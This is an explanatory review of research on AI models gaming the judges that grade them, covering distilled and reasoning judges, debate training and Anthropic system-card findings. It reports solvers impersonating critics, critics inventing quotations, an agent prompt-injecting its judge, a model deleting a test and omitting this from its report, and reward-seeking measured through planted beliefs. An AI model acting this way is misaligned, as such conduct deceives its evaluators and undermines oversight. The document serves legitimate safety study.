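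The most likely explanation is that distillation copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. The model never trained against gpt-oss-120b itself, but it trained for more than a thousand steps against a judge that imitated it. A small judge that only outputs a score learns which features of a response tend to go with high scores. Many different sets of features would give the right scores for ordinary responses but different scores for unusual ones. As the model trains, it moves towards unusual responses that exploit errors specific to the small judge. A distilled judge instead learns a way of reaching the score, such as checking whether the request breaks a policy and whether the refusal gives a reason. If that reasoning gives a response a 9, the reference judge's reasoning probably will too.

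Liu and colleagues conclude only that access to the reference judge's reasoning was essential. A direct test would be to distil the small judge from another model and see whether the resulting policy fools that model more than it fools gpt-oss-120b.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect. The 8-billion-parameter judges wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring at low effort, 200 at medium effort and 982 at high effort. More reasoning gives the small judge more to copy. It may also make it harder for a simple trick to score well, so the policy has to keep searching until it finds a better one. This fits with the finding that policies got high scores from the low-effort judge sooner than from the medium-effort one.

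The paper describes reasoning judges as more effective, which is true by its chosen measure, gpt-oss-120b's score. But the model behind the headline result got its scores by refusing to answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes the result more accurately, saying that the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the reference judge. The survey lists protecting the reference judge as an open problem and cites only the reasoning-judge paper for it.

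Copied weaknesses can't fully explain why the trick worked on GPT-4.1, since none of the small judges imitated it. Perhaps a trick that gets past a thousand tokens of scrutiny is more likely to work on other judges too. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses. Arena-Hard's other standard judge is Google's Gemini 2.5, but Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 because its fixed versions make results easier to reproduce. So we don't know how well the invented rules would work on another company's judge.

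Other kinds of error do carry over from one company's model to another's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B learned to solve maths word problems with its own verdicts as the reward. The researchers then showed the solutions from three runs to Qwen3-4B, a judge from the Chinese company Alibaba. In two of the runs, the share of wrong solutions that Qwen accepted rose from 34.5% to more than 60%, while the share of solutions that were correct stayed near 24%. The wrong solutions were presented convincingly but contained no invented rules. In the third run, Gemma hadn't learned to inflate its own verdicts, and Qwen's error rate fell slightly.

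### One policy, and judges from 2025

Of the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies, only the Llama policy showed the full effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models but didn't investigate further. Llama models aren't generally quicker to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies could overwrite the program that tested their code. After imitating examples that included some cheating, two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

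Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. If Qwen models rarely find this strategy, most published experiments would miss it even where the judge is vulnerable.

Both fooled judges date from 2025. Much stronger models are now available, but researchers still use the older ones. In July 2026, *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* used GPT-4.1 to confirm results that a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had given on Arena-Hard-V2 and three other benchmarks. Nothing suggests that the models trained in that paper manipulated either judge, but a second judge adds little assurance if the same trick works on both.

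No one seems to have published a test of invented rules on a 2026 judge, so the evidence about this strategy is indirect. The general finding that models learn to exploit a fixed judge has held up well. Kenton and colleagues report that a single model trained on a language model's verdicts learned to exploit that judge in every set-up they tried.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers the most relevant comparison because it used gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. The judge marked rubric criteria on medical and science questions, and three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked its marks. Of the criteria that the model being trained had newly gained credit for, all three rejected 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Neither share grew during training. The errors were ordinary, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response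 met only one part.

The same judge that gave full marks to an invented policy was fairly robust here. Having a rubric may have helped, since a refusal contains none of the facts that earn points on a medical rubric. But the model being trained was also a Qwen model, so it may never have found the strategy.

Larger judges seem harder to exploit, at least within a family. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies on school-level maths problems against several judges. Among wrong answers that a judge would initially have rejected, Wang measured the share it accepted late in training. For the smallest policy, that share was 98% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 82% with the 3-billion version and 37% with the 7-billion version. Size was a poor guide across families, since the share was 85% with a 7-billion OLMo judge. The wrong answers were mostly fluent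 solutions containing a mistake. But Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and the Llama policy's scores didn't rise sharply until at least step 700, so short runs could easily end before a policy discovers an exploit that elaborate.

A newer judge also did well against known tricks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 471 maths problems, with stock phrases in place of answers. The judge accepted a generic opening to a line of reasoning on 1.5% of the problems, a single word asserting truth on 0.4%, and the other phrases on none. Even if the policy had kept writing such phrases at its highest unprompted rate, they would have earned credit less than once every six training steps, so the researchers didn't think this judge worth training against. This is encouraging for known tricks, but the Llama policy invented a different rule for each request, and a fixed list of phrases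 wouldn't have included them.

Training against a reasoning judge can also go wrong without any dispute about the grading. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a judge that reasons about two responses before scoring and ranking them. After this training, when users asked for English, the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead, and the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. Mixing in tasks with checkable answers didn't fix the problem, and the developers left this stage out of the model they released.

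## Debaters who argue about the judge and each other's conduct

In the training runs described so far, no one contradicted the claims a policy made to its judge. Even the pairwise judge compared responses that were generated independently. Debate adds an opponent. In its usual form, two models argue before a less knowledgeable judge, and each earns more reward if the judge sides with it.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. A person who can't assess a long answer might still be able to check one step of it, and an opponent has a reason to point out the wrong step. The proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds the condition that models must get better at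 refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

An opponent can therefore win by exposing a false claim of compliance, or by making a false accusation that the judge believes.

### Debates about a story the judge hadn't read

In early experiments, the judge knew less than the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the design that Julian Michael and colleagues used in 2023. The debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge hadn't. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being wrong.

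These rules left little room for disputing the evaluation. The researchers fixed the question and the two possible answers in advance, so a debater gained nothing by restating the task. Debaters could also use certified quotations, which the judge could trust to be in the story. A debater could still quote a line out of context, but the opponent could quote the lines around it.

Kenton and colleagues summarise mixed results from these early experiments. Very short debates in 2022 didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debates between skilled humans did, but debates between GPT-4 debaters didn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models improved accuracy, again with the story hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can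 read the passage too. Some of the benefit may have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which matters much less when the judge already has the whole problem and answer.

### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate reduces reward hacking during training. They gave the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, competition maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and quickly passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run, where they trained the policy on them directly.

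A single policy played two roles, a solver called Alice and a critic called Bob. The three formats take their names from the order of the turns:

- In A, the judge reads only the solver's solution.
- In AB, it also reads the critic's reply.
- In ABA, the solver answers the critic before the judge decides.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest, so a solver that wins six votes gets 0.75 and its critic gets 0.25. Both players reason privately before they write. A player loses reward if its critique or rebuttal exceeds the length limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.

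This judge had to decide only whether the solver's original final answer was right, whereas a human debating competition rewards performance. Its instructions were to ignore persuasive language and to examine the critique carefully, because the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution. The judge also had to count a solution as wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the solver might have made the theorem up.

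To track the judge's accuracy, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the known answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the answers scores 0.

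Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 12 of the 30 wrong ones is right 81% of the time and has an MCC of 0.53. Now suppose the solver learns to persuade the judge to accept all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The judge is still right 73% of the time, but its MCC halves to 0.27. MCC would also fall if a dishonest critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect hacking by either player.

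### The solver alone with the judge

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver had learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic in passages approving its own work. About 90% of solutions contained such passages 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

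The solver's instructions may have prompted it to impersonate Bob. They described him as an opponent who would look for errors, and they made the solver's reward depend on convincing a judge. Bob did not take part in format A, so the solver could write his lines itself.

One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question was how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver answered 128 by assuming that letter 9 was always still to come and was always typed first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and summing these over all 128 subsets of the seven letters gives 704.

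After its solution, the solver added notes saying that Bob found no flaws and that the judge easily followed every step. It then added several lines about being rewarded. The real judge accepted the answer of 128, but its explanation put letter 9 last, while the solution had put it first. The judge didn't notice the difference.

A trick like this works on almost any problem, so it applies more widely than a mathematical skill. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from an answer checker, and the difference was larger when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They conclude that convincing a judge, honestly or not, is easier to generalise than solving maths problems correctly.

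### What the critic changed

Adding a critic raised the solver's best accuracy on held-out problems by about two points:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge, solver and critic (AB) | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is really higher with a critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran format A three times, AB four times and the answer checker once.

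After its peak, the lone solver's accuracy declined with further training, whereas accuracy under AB levelled off and the judge's MCC stayed roughly stable for much longer. This matters more than the peak itself because, on a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't tell when the lone solver had peaked and would probably train it for too long. Training under AB was slower, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

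A good critique gave the judge something specific to check. In one case the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, and its answer came to about 15.86. The critic objected that this value was unattainable, because a cubic equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root at that point. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. (The true minimum is about 15.97, so a quick plausibility check would hardly have caught the error.)

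When the solver correctly found both solutions to a geometric sequence problem, the critic accused it of contradicting its own condition and failing to rule out other answers. The same judge redid the derivation and rejected the critique.

Under AB, the solver's late solutions no longer showed the impersonation, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critics mostly pointed to skipped steps and unjustified claims, or objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording. Kenton and colleagues don't list exposing impersonation among the critics' strategies. Perhaps impersonation stopped helping the solver once the judge had a concrete objection to examine. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which behaviours debate prevents, or why.

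Complaints about wording, such as asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex, are themselves procedural moves. They rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few, and each vote out of eight is worth 0.125 to the critic. One version of the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but it did not stay honest through training. It often conceded early on but rarely did by late training, when it behaved just like critics instructed to argue against the solution.

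### A weaker judge, and invented quotations

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Each added turn now helped. The judge's MCC held up best under ABA, then AB, then A, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. They plot these results as curves and don't give the gain from each turn in points. With the rebuttal, accuracy after training with the weakened judge nearly matched that of AB with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had not helped.

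The players' arguments were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes by the solver.

An accusation of misreading sounds relevant to the judge's task, unlike a complaint about the opponent's manners. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solver who misread the problem has probably got it wrong. The judge had both the problem and the solution, so it could have checked the accusation. It failed to do so, and a judge that has fewer than 50 words and can't reason in private has little room to check anything.

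Certifying quotations, as in the story experiments, would have stopped the fabrications. A short program can check whether a quoted line appears in the solution, but this debate didn't use one. Even with that check, a critic could misinterpret a real line or allege a misreading without quoting anything. Testing those claims still requires a judge that rereads the problem or an opponent who can reply.

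In ABA, the solver can reply. In one example, the solver had correctly derived the answer 529, and the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative without naming any error in it. The solver accused the critic of misrepresenting its argument, then restated the derivative and the conclusion it had drawn. The judge ruled for the solver in four sentences. The rebuttal contained both an accusation and a calculation, so it is unclear which persuaded the judge. More generally, solvers used capitals and accusatory language in their rebuttals, just as critics did in their attacks. But under ABA the weakened judge focused on the mathematics again, which Kenton and colleagues consider tentative evidence for extra turns.

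Some solvers were also instructed to give wrong answers. They did so at first, and one stated in its visible solution that its answer was supposed to be wrong. They soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge claimed nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting the claims. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. This may be because false claims reduce the votes for good and bad solutions by a similar amount, so the better ones still get more votes.

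### When the critic becomes the problem

The solver's resilience matters because Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard everything else. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as forcefully as possible, whatever the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie. Under this plan, a critic's false accusation is harmless as long as the solver keeps learning to give correct answers.

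But a critic can also win so often that the solver stops learning. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its critique to the solution, while the solver must write a solution that withstands any critique. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players, and they call the quality of the critiques perhaps their most pressing limitation. They also cite a similar experiment by another group in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

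Word limits restrict honest critics too, since explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words. The scoring rule also makes their job harder, because a flawed derivation can end in the right answer. Even a judge that accepts the criticism may have to solve the whole problem before ruling.

Another experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption behind the 2018 proposal. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or voted too erratically, for the critic to learn from it. In either case, being able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones didn't make a critic good at persuading this judge.

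Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why critics help some judges and not others. They gave five weaker judges a stronger model's answers to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, with a critic and without one (consultancy). The critics were not trained to win and could agree with the answer. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on correct and on incorrect answers) by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

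In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Once a critic had spoken, the rate at which those judges checked answers fell by tens of percentage points. A false accusation would easily mislead a judge like that. The experiment can't separate the effect of the critic's advantage from the effect of how the judge treated objections, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added maths problems and described the pattern as a capability threshold that the judge has to exceed.

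Rebuttals made no measurable difference in those experiments, but they lowered accuracy in one setting of a separate study. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each problem and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic corrected this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy a little further. On formal proofs written in Lean, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy while the solver won more often, so it seems to have given the solver another chance to mislead the judge.

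Arcadia also found that selecting the most damaging critiques worked no better than using ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues got a different result in preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Both findings may be right, because selecting the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives few chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks, and a long training run gives far more.

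### Human judges and AI judges

All of these judges were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared them with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it:

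| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard from a single consultant didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after), which suggests that having an opponent mattered.

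The paper's title overstates the contrast. People improved most, but they started below chance and ended less than eight points above it. Every AI judge in the table except Gemma finished well ahead of them. Most of the AI judges probably knew the facts already and had little room to improve.

To leave more room for debate to improve accuracy, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a general view of each topic, which was false half the time. Starting accuracy fell to around 50%. Debate then significantly improved accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%), but not for the other three large models. When Claude Sonnet 4 started from a false view, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, the judges had conflicting instructions to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its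 assigned view may have been following the first instruction.

Letting AI judges discuss a debate with each other could make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. It did not make human judges more accurate, but a vote weighted by each person's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

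The debaters in this study were not trained to win, so it is unclear how the human participants would respond to a critic that had learned to fabricate quotations. The participants also had no source text, so they had no certified quotations to help them spot fabricated ones.

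## A coding agent that tried to instruct the judge rejecting its work

The solvers and critics in those debates learned to influence their judge over a long training run. A coding agent at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried something similar in the middle of a job, after a judge rejected its work several times.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the incident. Anthropic held the model back from general release, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic staff had been using early versions since 24 February, and an automated system reviewed the records of that use for misbehaviour.

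### The incident

An early version of the model was working on a coding task in which an AI judge accepted or rejected each submission. The agent knew about the judge. The judge rejected its submission several times, partly for valid reasons and partly because of an error in the harness, the software that ran the task. The agent then tried a simple prompt injection against the judge, and identified it as one in its extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

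Anthropic thought this kind of injection very unlikely to fool most language models, and its account doesn't include the judge's response. The incident is therefore evidence of what an agent will try, but provides little evidence of how easily judges are fooled.

Anthropic counted fewer than 10 such instances in early internal use and found none in the final version. It doesn't say how often an agent faced a judge that kept rejecting its work, so it's hard to tell whether fewer than 10 is many or few. It's also unclear whether Anthropic found none in the final version because it had adjusted the training several times to reduce reckless behaviour, or because the unusual circumstances didn't come up again.

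Short tests could easily miss an agent that tries an injection only after several rejections. Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking the first version before letting staff use it as an agent, and later concluded that those checks had put too little pressure on it in long tasks.

### A move chosen after failing

The Llama policy invented usage rules out of habit, possibly without any notion of a judge. The Mythos agent submitted code first and tried to instruct the judge only when the code kept failing. It could also name what it was doing. Nothing suggests that it had practised on this judge, so this looks like the unprompted injection that Lermen and Kvapil warned about in 2023.

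A habit learned against one judge may fail on another, so replacing the judge will sometimes expose it. That wouldn't help much here, since an agent that knows about prompt injection can try it on any judge it is aware of. But this agent wrote down its plan, so anyone monitoring its reasoning could have read it.

Training may still have played a part by making the agent generally willing to work around obstacles. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs in internal use. These were most common when the agent lacked the access it needed, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from finishing. A faulty harness is one such obstacle. In training, where the tasks differed, an automated review flagged about 0.2% of episodes because the model expanded its access after being blocked.

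### Reasoning about a grader without mentioning it

An agent that plans to influence its judge won't always say so. Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders (the judges or ordinary programs that score a model's work) both in the model's text and in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a token. To interpret the activations, it used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes them in words.

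In one training task, the model used macros even though the instructions prohibited macros, Python and scripts. At the top of its script, it also set an unused variable whose name falsely indicated that there were no macros. The verbalizer described the activations at that point as a "compliance marker" and a trick aimed at possible checkers, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading.

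In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It reported that the five tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens. These mentions included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

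These are two cases from a small number of training episodes. Anthropic didn't test whether the hidden reasoning caused the behaviour, and verbalizer output is sometimes made up. In the macro case, at least, it's hard to think of another use for the variable.

### Noting a grader and playing to it

A model does nothing wrong by knowing that a grader exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model released in June, therefore distinguishes nominal grader awareness, in which the model only registers that there is a grader, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

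To measure them, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each training transcript. They used a natural language autoencoder, another tool that turns activations into words, to describe the activations at each token, and checked the descriptions for references to grading. Claude then read the relevant descriptions with a summary of the task and transcript and decided whether the awareness was unstated and which kind it was.

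The researchers had also sorted their coding environments (training tasks together with their scoring) by the risk that a model could exploit an AI grader. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost nowhere else. Claude saw a summary of the environment before assigning labels, which may have influenced them.

The researchers also ran a cruder check that avoids that problem. They compared the model's activations on a short sentence about writing code with its activations on the same sentence plus a mention of grading. The difference is a direction inside the network that roughly corresponds to grader awareness. Transcripts from the high-risk environments lay further along that direction than other transcripts. Within those environments, the transcripts that the first method had labelled aware lay further along it than the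 rest. This supports the finding that the model was aware of the grader more than it supports dividing that awareness into two kinds.

In the high-risk environments, awareness increased during training, and nominal awareness increased more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor checked the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task. It flagged far fewer episodes, but the share it flagged also rose. The made-up guidelines resemble the Llama policy's invented rules, though here the model may only have been guessing at the grader's criteria.

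Researchers can also push a model's activations away from such a direction, a technique called steering. When they steered the model away from grader awareness, three habits became less common:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- advertising its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The last of these is a compliance claim. The reward from the training grader also fell, most of all when the researchers steered against the idea of using a style that exploits an AI judge. The solutions seemed to change little, although Anthropic didn't quantify this. So some of the reward appears to have depended on how the model talked about its work. Anthropic counted all the declarations, whether true or false, so some may have been true.

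The model showed little grader awareness when Anthropic's staff used it for real coding. To find out why, the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits and the reward declined, but awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage the habits.

Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and saw no serious effect on the model's behaviour. It didn't try the reverse experiment of steering the model towards grader awareness, which would directly test whether this kind of awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its graders.

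### How often models write about graders

By September, the written reasoning alone contained many references to graders or rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how often the model makes such references in its own text, which it calls verbalized grader awareness. Claude Opus 4.8 read each full transcript and answered yes or no to whether this occurred, ignoring cases where the prompt had already mentioned grading.

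At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader in most of its agentic coding episodes of above-median length, and the rate changed little over the run. Claude Opus 5 had a similar rate on matched tasks from 16 environments, though Anthropic had chosen those environments because awareness of grading was high in them. In the environments that train the model to be honest and harmless, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying there, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct can undermine the developer's oversight.

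The flat rate and the rise in Mythos 5 can both be true. One measure covers what the model writes, the other mostly covers what it leaves unwritten, and the two come from different models and environments.

Anthropic doesn't think that most of the flagged transcripts involve gaming the grader. Its figures on cheating partly support that view. In one large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Cheating here meant getting answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. But on the environments that recent models shared, every model was flagged for attempting to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest.

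A different classifier looked for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes from Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% from Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. Anthropic built the classifier to catch only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Awareness of being tested is related but broader, since a model can suspect a test without thinking about its score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge with access to readings of the model's internals linked such a suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of the simulated scenarios. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

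### Measuring reward-seeking

Counting how often a model mentions a grader can't establish that thoughts about the grader affect what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed accordingly. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

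They define reward-seeking as basing one's behaviour on what one believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model that always skips difficult tests may be following a narrow habit without considering reward, and a reward-seeker may behave impeccably because it expects good behaviour to score well. The Mythos agent only partly fits the definition, because it acted on its knowledge of the judge but tried to override the judge's preferences rather than satisfy them.

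Reward-seeking is sometimes visible in what a model writes. An OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in its input described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and they may distrust claims in a prompt. So Højmark and colleagues trained such beliefs into models, using invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treated them as fact.

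They trained two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the opposing authority prefers them)

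Some invented figures show why it takes two copies:

| What drives the model | Rate when the grader prefers comprehensions | Rate when the leadership prefers them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| The leadership's preference | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Having just read a lot about comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

With only the first copy, the model in the last row would look like a reward-seeker.

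To validate the method, the team applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. The grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in that version and 33 in the original. A version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, had learned the hacking less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to flatter.

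They then tested successive saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed near zero. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders specifically. But a later checkpoint could also show a larger grader gap because it absorbed the documents better, so the comparison depends on all the checkpoints having absorbed them about equally well.

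The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint was far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint behaved much the same with either belief.

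In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a model it had deliberately trained on exploitable tasks misbehaved severely when there was evidently a grader but appeared aligned when there was no clear grader.

A good score on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of safety when a model is reward-seeking, because the model may be behaving well only because it thinks it is being graded. Penalising bad behaviour may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may learn only that the grading criteria have changed, and they recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.

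## When an objection to the evaluation is correct

Most of the procedural moves described so far were bogus, but a judge that ignored all such moves would also ignore a candidate who could prove that the grading was wrong. The Mythos agent had some cause for complaint, since a fault in the harness contributed to its rejections, even though a prompt injection was the wrong response.

### How often the grading is wrong

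Even an evaluation that relies on programs instead of judges can reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark Li used, checks each patch with tests the model never sees. Experts screened its 500 problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a new review of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected working patches. In 18.8%, they checked for features the task hadn't asked for. The rate is probably lower among problems that o3 solved easily, but these 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

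One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name fails with an import error.

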